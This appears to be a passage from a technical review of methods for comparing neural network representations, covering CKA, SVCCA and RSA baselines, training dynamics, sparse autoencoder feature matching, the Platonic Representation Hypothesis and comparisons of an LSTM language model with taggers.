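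They applied this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that vision and language models converge as they become more capable. The test used 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models, with up to eight times as many neurons as inputs. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours two models share. That measure's chance level is only 10/(n − 1), or 0.01, at any width. Much of the trend in CKA evidently came from width and depth. But with so few inputs for such wide layers, a weaker convergence in overall geometry would be hard to detect, and a correlation of 0.45 doesn't rule it out.

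### What each baseline isolates

A score above the shuffled level shows only that two layers respond to the same inputs in related ways. Other baselines help explain why.

| Baseline | What it preserves | What a higher score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Each layer's own geometry | The layers' responses to the same inputs are related |
| Untrained network | Architecture and inputs | Training added to the similarity |
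| Model trained on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs and the act of training | The true labels added to the similarity |
| Same network, another seed | Everything except starting weights and data order | The pair is more alike than two runs of one recipe |

An untrained network is a useful baseline because random weights preserve some of the similarity between inputs. For example, two photographs with nearly the same pixels usually produce similar activations after passing through random filters.

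Training on shuffled labels still changes a network, because it can memorise its examples even when there is no rule to learn. This baseline therefore separates the effects of fitting data in general from those of learning a particular task. What the baseline controls for depends on how the labels are shuffled. A tagger can only memorise if each occurrence of a word gets a random tag, but it has to learn to recognise words if every word has one fixed random tag. If a real tagger is more similar to the other model than this second baseline is, it must share something with that model beyond the identity of words.

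The score between two training runs that differ only in their random seed usually serves as a ceiling. A score of 0.55 between different models is high if those two runs score 0.6, but low if they score 0.95. Kornblith and colleagues used both a ceiling and a floor, untrained networks, when they compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In the early layers, the two kinds of trained network were similar to each other and much less similar to the untrained ones. Much of what the early layers had in common therefore came from training, not just from the architecture.

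### When the inputs already resemble one another

Shuffling cannot reveal similarity between layers that comes from the inputs themselves. When two layers both represent near-identical pictures similarly, shuffling destroys this similarity along with every other kind. Debiasing and adding more inputs don't remove it, because it is real and not a sampling error.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of an image classifier, then compared their first layers with CKA. The score was 0.99. The original classifier and a version trained further on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although these two should have much more in common. Both comparisons used just 20 images, so finite-sample bias may have raised both scores.

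Their correction estimates how much of each layer's similarity table the inputs can explain, and subtracts it. Let K⁰ be the table of similarities between the raw inputs, such as the dot products of their pixels, and K a layer's table. The corrected table is

K − αK⁰, where α = Σᵢⱼ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

This choice of α is the ordinary least-squares fit. Cui and colleagues do the same for the other layer and then compare the corrected tables. RSA can use the corrected distances directly, but CKA needs one more step because the subtraction can produce negative eigenvalues, which a table of dot products cannot have. Cui and colleagues drop the negative eigenvalues and rescale the rest. In the example, the random pair fell to 0.43 and the related pair to 0.72, which puts them in the expected order.

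In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether the measures could tell 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones, using one block of layers at a time. In the fourth of eight blocks, corrected CKA identified every trained pair, while ordinary CKA identified none or 28 percent, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. From the fifth block onwards, even corrected CKA identified almost none. Cui and colleagues suggest that deep layers may depend on the inputs in ways that simple subtraction cannot remove, or that networks trained on different classes really do differ in those layers.

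The correction hardly helped to predict behaviour. The rank correlation between differences in representation and differences in accuracy on distorted images rose from 0.139 to 0.145. The correction can also remove too much. A network may keep similar inputs together because its task requires it, and the subtraction removes that similarity too. Reporting the score with and without the correction, next to an untrained baseline, shows how much the result depends on the correction.

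### One token or an average?

In a language model, a row of the activation matrix can hold the activations for one token or their average over all the tokens in a text. Using single tokens gives many more rows, about 25 per sentence in Kornblith and colleagues' test on transformers. But tokens from one sentence share a topic and a context, so they provide less information than the same number of independent inputs. A shuffling test has to account for this grouping, for instance by exchanging tokens only within a sentence or by moving whole blocks of tokens together. The same applies to positions within an image.

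Averaging activations over tokens changes what the score measures. Suppose each token's activations are the sum of a part shared by the whole sentence and a part specific to the token. If the specific parts are independent, averaging 25 tokens divides their variance by 25 and leaves the shared part unchanged. Averages therefore suit questions about topic or overall meaning, while questions about parts of speech need single tokens. Averages also make it possible to compare models that split text into different tokens, since their single-token rows would not correspond. However, averaging leaves only one row per text, which raises the chance level. The vision and language comparison above had only 1,024 rows for this reason.

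### A few neurons with very large activations

Distances in a language model can depend almost entirely on a handful of neurons. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 768 neurons per layer. In two late layers of XLNet, a single neuron contributed more than 99 percent of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In the last layer, the strongest neuron had a mean activation of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

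Subtracting each neuron's mean does not solve the problem, because these activations also vary a great deal. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one neuron from BERT's eleventh layer, the new similarities explained only 4.6 percent of the variance in the old ones. Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions. They also set one neuron at a time to zero and found that the dominant neurons were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions. The dominant neurons' activity was closely related to a token's position and to punctuation. Two language models could therefore get a high RSA score largely because both encode a token's position.

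CKA is especially sensitive to a neuron with unusually high variance. If one neuron in a layer of 768 uncorrelated neurons has ten times the standard deviation of the others, it holds only 12 percent of the variance. But CKA weights directions by squared variance when it compares a layer with itself, so this neuron gets 93 percent of the weight. If its standard deviation were 300 times that of the others, it would hold over 99 percent of the variance, and SVCCA would discard all the other neurons. Plain CCA is unaffected because it ignores the scale of each neuron.

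Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, cosine similarities agreed better with people's judgements of which words are alike. However, standardising treats each neuron separately, so the score no longer stays the same when a layer is rotated beforehand. It also magnifies neurons that barely respond to anything. Calculating each neuron's share of the variance first takes little effort and shows whether standardising is needed.

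## What have comparisons shown about training and about separately trained networks?

### Lower layers settle first

Raghu and colleagues first used SVCCA to follow networks through training. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and a residual network, which adds each block's input back to its output. They compared every layer at many points in training with every layer of the finished network. In both networks, the layers near the input reached their final form first and the higher layers followed roughly in order, apart from the very top ones. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, showed the same order.

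This pattern arises partly because a layer's activations depend on its own weights and those of every layer below it. Changing the second layer's weights usually alters the eighth layer's activations, but changing the eighth layer's weights cannot alter the second layer's activations. Lower layers also need to change less during training, because random filters already preserve some of the similarity between images. The very top layers may be an exception because the labels determine what they have to produce.

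Morcos and colleagues found the same order with PWCCA in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, trained to predict the next word. Cosine and Euclidean distance, applied directly to the activations, also showed this order, but with much more noise. Comparing activations directly is fair here because a network's neurons keep their identity during training. In a deeper LSTM, the pattern changed noticeably when the researchers replaced PWCCA's weighted average with the plain mean. A two-layer language model discussed in the next section showed the opposite order.

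If lower layers finish learning early, training them further achieves little. Raghu and colleagues used this idea in freeze training, which stops updating layer i of an L-layer network once a fraction i/L of the training time has passed. In a network with ten layers that need equal computation, layers train for 55 percent of the run on average, so the method avoids about 45 percent of the computation for gradients and weight updates. The network still runs every layer in the forward pass.

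Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, freezing improved accuracy on new images in both the convolutional and the residual network. Raghu and colleagues liken it to early stopping, which ends training before a network fits its examples too closely, except that each layer stops at its own time. The improvement is better evidence than the similarity curves were that late changes in the lower layers are unnecessary, but it doesn't show that lower layers need less training than higher ones. The natural control would be to freeze layers from the top down on the same schedule.

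### How many directions a layer needs

Directions within a layer also settle at different times. Morcos and colleagues used CCA to compare a layer early in training with the same layer halfway through, then picked the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched directions. The best-matched directions stayed in the layer for the rest of training. The worst-matched directions soon lost any correlation with it, which fits the idea that they were noise.

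In a related experiment, Raghu and colleagues trained two networks from different seeds and ranked the directions that SVCCA aligned between them. They then kept only the top k directions in one network's layer and passed the result to the layers above, without retraining. With 25 directions, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512 neurons in the layer. Accuracy was much lower when they kept neurons instead of directions, whether they chose the neurons at random or took the most active ones. Restricting the top 20 directions to 100 neurons also lowered accuracy, so they concluded that each direction was spread over at least five neurons on average.

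This suggests a way to shrink a network. If P is the k-by-n matrix that extracts the chosen directions, the product Wx in the next layer becomes (WPᵀ)(Px). With 512 neurons in both layers and k = 25, this reduces the multiplications from 262,144 to 25,600. Raghu and colleagues compressed several consecutive top layers this way, in one case to 0.35 of their original size, with hardly any loss of performance.

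The experiment does not show why these directions work so well. SVCCA selects directions with high variance in each network and then ranks them by agreement between the two, so high variance alone might explain the result. A comparison with one network's top principal components would test this, whereas a comparison with single neurons cannot. Part of the reason 25 directions are enough may be that a network needs few directions to tell ten classes apart.

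To see where a network forms its classes, Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer of a residual network trained on ImageNet with its final scores for five classes: fire engine, two kinds of terrier, husky and Eskimo dog. The similarity curve for fire engine rose earliest. The curves for the two terriers nearly coincided, as did those for the husky and the Eskimo dog.

When one side is a single output, CCA gives one correlation, which equals the correlation between that output and its best linear prediction from the layer. The curves are therefore close to what a probe for each class score would show. The agreement between similar breeds is less surprising because a picture that scores high for husky probably scores high for Eskimo dog too.

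### Networks that generalise and networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to test whether networks that learn a real rule resemble one another more than networks that memorise random labels. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with the same set of shuffled labels. Both groups reached almost zero error on the training images.

In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were clearly more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks differed from each other as much as they differed from the networks trained on true labels. Within each group, the networks' outputs agreed almost perfectly on the training images, as their near-zero error requires. On new images, the outputs agreed only among the networks trained on true labels.

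Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks may have agreed partly because they all sorted inputs into the same five groups. The memorising networks shared one set of random labels, so they also sorted the training images into identical groups, yet their later hidden layers differed. Sorting inputs into the same groups is therefore not enough to make hidden layers agree. Images that truly belong to one class share visual features, which presumably lead different networks to similar solutions. Even so, the networks trained on true labels were far from identical in their later hidden layers.

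The broad result also holds for plain CCA and SVCCA, but some details depend on the measure. Both give larger distances between the early layers than PWCCA does. Plain CCA also does not detect a rise in similarity among the generalising networks over the last two layers.

Cosine and Euclidean distance show no difference between the groups. Morcos and colleagues take this as a point in favour of CCA, but these distances pair neurons by position, which makes little sense for networks trained from different seeds. RSA doesn't pair neurons this way, so the failure of these distances isn't evidence of whether RSA would fail too.

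### Wider networks agree more

Morcos and colleagues then multiplied the width of every layer by factors from 0.25 to 7 and trained five networks at each width. The average PWCCA distance between networks of the same width fell from about 0.47 for the narrowest to 0.28 for the widest. Before training, the distance fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63 across the same widths, so most of the effect appeared during training.

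A difference in chance levels cannot explain why wide networks look more similar to each other. Every comparison used the same number of neurons, 128 filters drawn at random from the last layer of each network, whatever its width. If anything, this sampling makes wide networks look less similar, because it leaves out more of each layer.

The experiment was motivated by the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network succeeds because it probably contains a small sub-network with lucky starting weights. If larger networks are more likely to contain the same lucky sub-network, they should end up more alike. A simpler explanation is that, in theory, the neurons of a very wide layer behave like random draws from one distribution of functions, and two large samples from the same distribution span similar subspaces. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

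Kornblith and colleagues confirmed the width effect with CKA in networks with up to 4,096 channels per layer. The similarity between networks approached 1 as they widened, and it levelled off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. CKA is biased upward in wide layers, but this bias is unlikely to explain scores this high. With 10,000 test images, unrelated layers would reach a CKA score of 0.9 only if their variance were spread evenly over about 9,000 directions. The effect therefore holds for two measures with different weaknesses.

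Networks that resembled each other more were more accurate on new images. Across pairs of networks, Morcos and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between PWCCA distance and test accuracy. They calculated the distances from training images alone and suggested that one could predict a network's accuracy this way without setting any data aside.

That suggestion goes well beyond the evidence, because the pairs differ in width. Wider networks are both more accurate and more similar, so width alone could produce the whole correlation. Testing the prediction would require networks of equal width whose accuracies differ for some other reason.

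Another of their experiments shows that networks can have similar accuracy even when the distance between their layers is large. They trained 200 networks of one design with different seeds and learning rates (the size of the steps that training takes), then compared their eighth layers. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates, although many had similar accuracy. Earlier work had found nearly the same clusters by deleting filters one after another and recording how quickly performance dropped. The clusters therefore reflect a real difference in how the networks work that accuracy on ordinary images does not reveal.

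### Different datasets, designs and depths

Early layers tend to be similar even when networks learn different things. The networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones, whichever dataset the test images came from. Using CCA, Raghu and colleagues found that the similarity between a convolutional and a residual network trained on the same data also declined in later layers. The memorising networks, which were trained on changed labels, differed mainly in their later layers too. Each of these three comparisons used a different measure.

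CKA can also reveal layers that don't improve a network's accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues took a convolutional network and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Accuracy rose from 94.1 to 95.0 percent with twice the layers, then fell to 93.2 percent with four times and 91.9 percent with eight times. In the deepest network, CKA showed that more than half the layers had representations nearly the same as the last layer's. Probes trained to predict the class from each layer confirmed this, because their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

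Kornblith and colleagues compared networks of different depths. With CKA, the extra layers of a deeper network appeared to fit between those of a shallower one. The other measures showed no clear correspondence, so this finding rests on CKA alone and has less support than the width effect. But the CCA-based measures also failed the layer-matching test on convolutional networks, so their results here are weak evidence against it.

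### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can separate the features that neurons mix together. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a vector of weights, the pattern it adds to the model's activations.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, compared these vectors between models. Their matrices have one row per feature instead of one row per input. Nothing says in advance which feature in one model corresponds to which in the other, so they had to match the rows first:

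1. Run the same text through both models and record how strongly each feature responds to each token.
2. Pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose responses correlate with it most.
3. Drop weakly correlated pairs, pairs that respond mostly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose top tokens have nothing in common, and cases where several features share one partner.
4. Put the vectors of the paired features in matching rows, calculate SVCCA and RSA, and repeat with random pairings.

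About 20 percent of the pairs usually remained after the third step. The best-known result compares layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, two of Google's open language models. The SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, while the RSA score was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. Middle layers tended to match best. For two versions of Llama 3, a model from Meta, Lan and colleagues kept just 7 percent of the pairs and got an SVCCA score of 0.3.

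They also compared groups of features related to one concept. The table shows the scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, two small language models. For a group of m features, the last column gives the average size of the correlation between two unrelated patterns, which is about 0.8/√(m − 1). That column is not from their work.

| Concept | Features | SVCCA, matched | SVCCA, random pairing | One unrelated pair of patterns |
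|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last two columns are almost identical, which suggests that these SVCCA scores use only one direction from each model. Averaging over many directions would give a much higher chance level. For example, with 24 features and 20 directions per model, at least 17 of the 20 correlations would have to equal 1. If the scores use a single direction, 0.83 means that the main difference among the emotion features is similar in the two models, but it does not measure similarity in the weaker directions. Using a single direction would also help explain why RSA, which uses the full distances between features, gives much lower scores.

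Random pairing is an easy baseline to beat because, unlike the matching step, it doesn't select the best partners. For the concept groups, Lan and colleagues added a fairer baseline by drawing random groups of features of the same sizes and matching them in the same way. The concept groups scored higher in every layer they tested. However, not every group clearly beat random pairing. For one pair of Gemma layers, 21 features for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for random pairing, with a p-value of 0.07.

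Lan and colleagues' other controls gave mixed results. Autoencoders trained on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights had little in common with those trained on the real model, and only 1 percent of pairs passed the filters, so the similarity depends on what the models learned. But two autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds averaged an SVCCA score of only 0.376 between matching layers. Lan and colleagues attribute this partly to short training. Two autoencoders for a one-layer model reached 0.94.

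A low score between two models may therefore come from the autoencoders. Filtering also affects the score. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing features that shared a partner raised it from 0.03 to 0.35. Lan and colleagues conclude that some groups of features recur across models, while many others appear in only one autoencoder. Given the filtering and the low RSA scores, the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

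### Do capable models converge on one representation?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make the much bolder claim that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Their main evidence is that larger vision models and larger language models are more alike in which things they represent as close together. Researchers compare the two kinds by giving a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the captions. One score is the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common, regardless of the distances to them.

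When Gröger and colleagues corrected for width and layer search, the tendency for similarity to rise with the language models' capability weakened in other measures as well as CKA, but not in shared neighbours. The correlation between similarity and capability fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance, and SVCCA lost its apparent trend. A second neighbour-based measure kept a correlation of about 0.87. Comparisons of video models with language models showed a similar contrast, although the trend in shared neighbours appeared only with the larger video models.

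Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to very close inputs, and it showed no alignment after correction. Models seem to place the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker because two models with identical distances must have identical neighbours, but not vice versa.

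*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Shared neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA and Procrustes are global measures that depend on them. The paper adds the missing combination, a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

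This measure can miss differences that RSA detects. Among the small layers, B and C contain the same patterns at opposite strengths, yet their trees share two of three links, the same score as for A and B. RSA with Pearson correlation gives 1.00 for A and B but −0.49 for B and C. Four inputs are far too few for a real test, since unrelated trees would share half their links on average. The chance level for n inputs is 2/n, or about 0.002 for the 1,024 pictures in the Platonic test.

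For each of the same 204 pairs of vision and language models, the trees overlapped more than expected by chance. The overlap generally grew with model size, even after correction. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

The tree is less global than this suggests, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. At least half its links are therefore nearest-neighbour links, and only the rest can carry information about larger structure. This overlap may explain much of the rank correlation of 0.968 between the tree score and the neighbour score across the pairs.

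Their test of distances is more convincing. They kept the same neighbours and links but gave each shared one a weight according to how well the two models agreed on its length:

w = exp( −|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ )

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two models, put on a common scale, and τ sets the tolerance. The table gives the weight for distances that differ by 10 percent and the average share of the original score that remained.

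| τ | Weight at a 10 percent difference | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall is unavoidable because the weights cannot exceed 1. More importantly, the trend with model size also flattened as the tolerance shrank, for both neighbours and trees. The figures for τ = 1 imply that the models' distances for a shared pair differ by very roughly a fifth. Whether that counts as agreement depends on how much the distances vary within each model, since a difference of a fifth can easily change the order of distances that are nearly equal.

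The two 2026 studies reach the same main conclusion, despite their dispute over scale. There is good evidence that larger vision and language models increasingly group the same inputs together, but little evidence that they converge on the same distances between inputs. Because You and colleagues reused the pictures and most of the methods from the earlier test, the two results are less independent than results from separate experiments would be.

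*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Their average CKA score was 0.612 after training but 0.864 with random weights. The paper attributes much of the similarity between models to their shared architecture and concludes that training makes them less alike.

In the image networks, by contrast, training reduced the PWCCA distances between networks at every width. The different measures may explain some of this disagreement. CKA depends mostly on the strongest directions, and in untrained language models these may reflect which tokens the text contains, which is the same for every model. The language-model result means that a high CKA score between two language models is weak evidence that they learned the same thing. It doesn't refute the claim that more capable models agree more, because that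 claim compares trained models with one another.

Representations can also be similar within a model family but not across families. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) studied how GPT-2 and Pythia models identify who receives something in a sentence about two people. They made variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect this task, and checked whether a model's activations were closer to those of its own variant than to those of another model. Their score is near 1 if neither is consistently closer and 0 if the variant is always closer.

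The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. The low score reflects a difference that earlier studies had found in the internal mechanisms the two families use for this task. Models can therefore broadly agree on which pictures and captions belong together but still represent a particular task differently.

Even strong convergence between models would not show what they converge on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on this. It adds that a representation depends on the chosen inputs as well as the model, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why representations agree.

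*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activity responds to horses and also to cows seen in poor light. It might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or dimly lit cow" and always be right. Both readings predict the same responses, so correlations can't be used to tell which is correct, even if a second model has the same pattern. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to consider how models use their representations in tasks.

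## How is a language model's inner layer compared with a model trained on a simpler task?

A high similarity score between two large models doesn't show what they have in common. One way to find out is to replace one of them with a model trained on a simpler task. Saphra and Lopez (2018) did this in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* to find out when a language model learns about grammar, word meaning and topic. They compared the language model with taggers, which assign each word a label such as "noun" or "verb".

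The comparison is based on the idea that if a layer encodes a property, it must resemble the layer of a model trained only to predict that property. For example, a language model may have to work out that a noun is likely to come next. A tagger that predicts the next word's part of speech has to do the same, and its layer has little other use. If the two layers respond to the same text in related ways, the language model has presumably learned about parts of speech too.

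If this argument is right, a layer that encodes the property will be similar to a layer of the model trained on the simpler task, so a low score would justify concluding that the layer lacks the property. To conclude from a high score that the layer has the property, we must also assume that nothing else would make the layers similar. Saphra and Lopez draw both kinds of conclusion, so they need both claims.

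### One language model and five taggers

The language model is an LSTM with an embedding layer and two recurrent layers. The embedding layer represents each word as a list of numbers that doesn't depend on context. The first recurrent layer combines that list with information it has kept from earlier words, and the second does the same with the first layer's output. A final step turns the second layer's activations into a probability for each possible next word. Saphra and Lopez trained the model for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on 227 million tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of about 20,000 words.

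The taggers have the same design as the language model, except that they have one recurrent layer and output a tag instead of a word. One recurrent layer gave better accuracy on topics than two, given the limited labelled text. The main taggers predict the tag of the next word, because a language model's activations at one word are supposed to predict the next. After reading "these" in "These cats live in that house", the part-of-speech tagger should output "noun", the tag for "cats". A second set of taggers labels the word just read.

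| Tags | Number of tags | Training tokens | Accuracy, next word | Accuracy, current word | Accuracy, shuffled tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 17 | 665,000 | 50% | 93% | 21% |
| Part of speech, fine | 36 | 943,000 | 51% | 95% | 14% |
| Semantic, coarse | 14 | 937,000 | 55% | 91% | 22% |
| Semantic, fine | 67 | 937,000 | 50% | 88% | 17% |
| Topic | 100 | 665,000 | 36% | 37% | 5% |

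Semantic tags divide words more by meaning. For instance, a comma gets a different tag depending on whether it stands for "and" or "or", or sets off a phrase that renames a noun. A word's topic tag is the Wikipedia article it comes from, so every word in the article on trains has the tag "Trains". The last column gives the accuracy of taggers trained on the same text with the tags shuffled.

### The comparison at each epoch

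The procedure has four steps:

1. Train each tagger to the end and leave it fixed.
2. After each epoch, run the language model and the tagger over the same 191,000 tokens of Wikipedia. Each token gives one row of each activation matrix.
3. Pair the two embedding layers, and pair each of the language model's recurrent layers with the tagger's only recurrent layer.
4. Calculate the SVCCA score for each pair, keeping 99 percent of each layer's variance before CCA.

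This produces a curve over 50 epochs for each layer and each set of tags. The text used for the comparison doesn't need labels, because the tags are needed only to train the tagger.

Saphra and Lopez set an upper bound by comparing the language model with a second one that had the same design and training data but different starting weights. The score rose during training to a maximum of about 0.64, and they did not expect any tagger to exceed it. They used the taggers trained on shuffled tags as a lower bound, and these taggers still scored above zero. They attribute this to the structure of the text, which shapes a network's layers even when the required outputs are random.

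Those scores could not be the result of using too few inputs. On 191,000 independent rows, two unrelated layers of 1,000 neurons would have a mean correlation of only about 0.06. The chance level is somewhat higher here because neighbouring tokens share context, so the rows are not fully independent.

They also checked whether layers should be paired by role. Within the language model, neighbouring layers were more similar than distant ones, but each layer was more similar to its counterpart in the second language model than to the other layers of its own model. This supports comparing recurrent layers with recurrent layers, although it doesn't show that a layer in a two-layer language model has the same role as the only recurrent layer in a tagger. In *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models* (2021), Saphra acknowledged that no theory requires corresponding layers to have high similarity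 scores. The reason to expect high scores is that corresponding layers usually have them in practice.

### Part of speech first, topic last

The recurrent layers were most similar to the coarse part-of-speech tagger. Both semantic taggers scored consistently lower, and the topic tagger scored lowest and took longest to settle. It scored even lower than a tagger trained on shuffled topics. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the language model learns to represent part of speech early in training because this quickly improves its predictions. In their view, the model first discards the context needed to identify a topic and only later benefits from keeping more of it.

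*Language Models Learn POS First* (2018), a shorter version of the work by Saphra and Lopez, reports the same order. Similarity to a part-of-speech tagger was high almost at once, peaked before the first cut in the learning rate, and then declined slightly, while similarity to a topic tagger kept rising. Saphra and Lopez rescaled the curves so that each property's highest score was 1, which makes the timing easy to compare but hides how much lower the topic scores were.

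That paper also has evidence that doesn't depend on a tagger. It measured how far the gradient for each word, the signal that changes the network's weights, was concentrated on a few neurons:

c(x) = √(Σxᵢ²) / Σ|xᵢ|

The ratio is 1 if x has only one nonzero entry, and smallest if all its entries are the same size. For common words such as pronouns and prepositions, which carry a lot of information about grammar, the gradients became concentrated early and then stabilised. For common nouns and verbs, which carry more information about topic, the gradients kept becoming more concentrated. This fits the proposed order, but the link from nouns to topic is indirect, since a model needs to learn about nouns for many other reasons.

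The embedding layers, by contrast, were very similar to those of every tagger at first and became less similar during training. Saphra and Lopez suggest that a network trained on any language task first learns the same easy facts about words, then replaces them with more specialised ones. They compare this to the common practice of starting a new model with word embeddings from an unrelated task.

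The first recurrent layer's similarity to all the taggers fell and then recovered. This complicates the claim about part of speech, because a change common to every tagger probably has little to do with any one set of tags. The differences between taggers are more informative than the fall and recovery they share.

The second recurrent layer settled slightly before the first, the reverse of what Raghu and colleagues found in a deeper LSTM. Saphra and Lopez suggest that their much larger dataset explains the difference. They first measured the layers after the model had trained on a full epoch of 227 million tokens, so the curves cannot show which layer changed faster before then.

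The ranking also depended on which word the taggers labelled. When they labelled the current word instead of the next one, the fine part-of-speech tagger became the most similar to the language model. The coarse tagger's similarity scores dropped sharply, even though it was right 93 percent of the time on current words and only 50 percent on next words. The score seems to depend heavily on whether both models are predicting what comes next, as well as on what they have learned about parts of speech.

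### Probes on the same language model

Saphra and Lopez also trained small nonlinear networks as probes on the language model's layers at each epoch. The probes' results stayed fairly flat throughout training, both for the current word's tag and for the next word's, while the language model's predictions improved and SVCCA showed its layers changing. Saphra and Lopez concluded that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns and used only SVCCA for the rest of the work.

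The SVCCA experiments also took hours, whereas the probe experiments took days. Each tagger needs training only once and can then be compared with every saved version of the language model, but probing requires a new probe for each layer at each epoch.

A simpler explanation for the flat curves is that the language model had learned most of what it would learn about parts of speech before the first measurement. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) tracked probes for nine tasks through the training of BERT models from five seeds, with extra measurements near the start. Part-of-speech scores rose steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and by step 10,000 they had passed 90 percent of their final value. The models had by then been trained on 133 million tokens, well under one epoch for the LSTM. The comparison is rough because BERT is a different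 kind of model and its tokens are often parts of words, but it shows how easily a measurement after one epoch could miss the rise.

Other work suggests that probes can track learning if the measurements start early enough. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) found that part-of-speech probes on ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, improved rapidly over the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. For RoBERTa, another relative, *Probing Across Time* (2021) found that 97 percent of the improvement on one set of linguistic probes came in the first fifth of training.

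Part of speech comes early in all these probe results, but they differ on what comes later. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) found that probes for grammar reached their best results before those for meaning, which kept improving. In ALBERT, all four probing tasks, including two that involve meaning, followed similar curves. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that topic converged as early as part of speech, which is a good reason not to assume that language models in general learn topic last. Their finding doesn't refute the late rise of topic in the LSTM, because their topic labels came from newsgroup posts and BERT reads a passage in both directions, while the LSTM sees only the words so far.

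Accuracy alone does miss some changes. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to send someone the correct tags by way of a probe:

L = −E[ Σ log₂ p(y | x) ] + KL(β ‖ γ)

The first term is the codelength needed to correct the probe's predictions, where p(y | x) is the probability the probe gives to the correct tag y for activations x. The second is the codelength needed to describe the probe, measured by how far the distribution of its weights, β, departs from a simple starting distribution, γ. A layer that makes the tags easy to read allows a short code. For part of speech, the codelength kept falling after accuracy had levelled off, and the directions the probe used kept shifting.

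The layers do keep changing, as SVCCA indicated. A probe can show that the change concerns part of speech, but an SVCCA score may change because of anything else the two layers share.

### Why a low score may be wrong

A layer can contain a property in a form that the tagger does not use. The four photographs from the earlier example are an extreme case. Pattern c, which groups the cat with the lorry and the dog with the car, is the product of patterns a and b. Layer A's two neurons are 10a and b, so together they determine c exactly. But c has a correlation of 0 with every weighted sum of the two neurons, so SVCCA would give layer A a score of 0 with a reference layer that contains only c. A probe with a nonlinear step could recover c by learning to multiply the signs of the two neurons.

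This is less of a problem for the language model's top recurrent layer. The model scores the next word with weighted sums of that layer's activations, so CCA should usually detect the distinctions the model uses there. The first recurrent layer feeds into another nonlinear layer, which could decode distinctions that are represented in a more complicated way.

A low score can also reflect a weak reference model. The topic tagger was right only 36 percent of the time, so its layer shows what a network learns when it partly masters the task. Some of its errors were unavoidable because the topic is hard to guess near the start of a passage, but the tagger is still a weak standard. Even two language models that learned the same task from the same data scored only 0.64 when compared with each other, so a moderate score with a tagger does not by itself show that some of the property is missing from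 the language model's layer.

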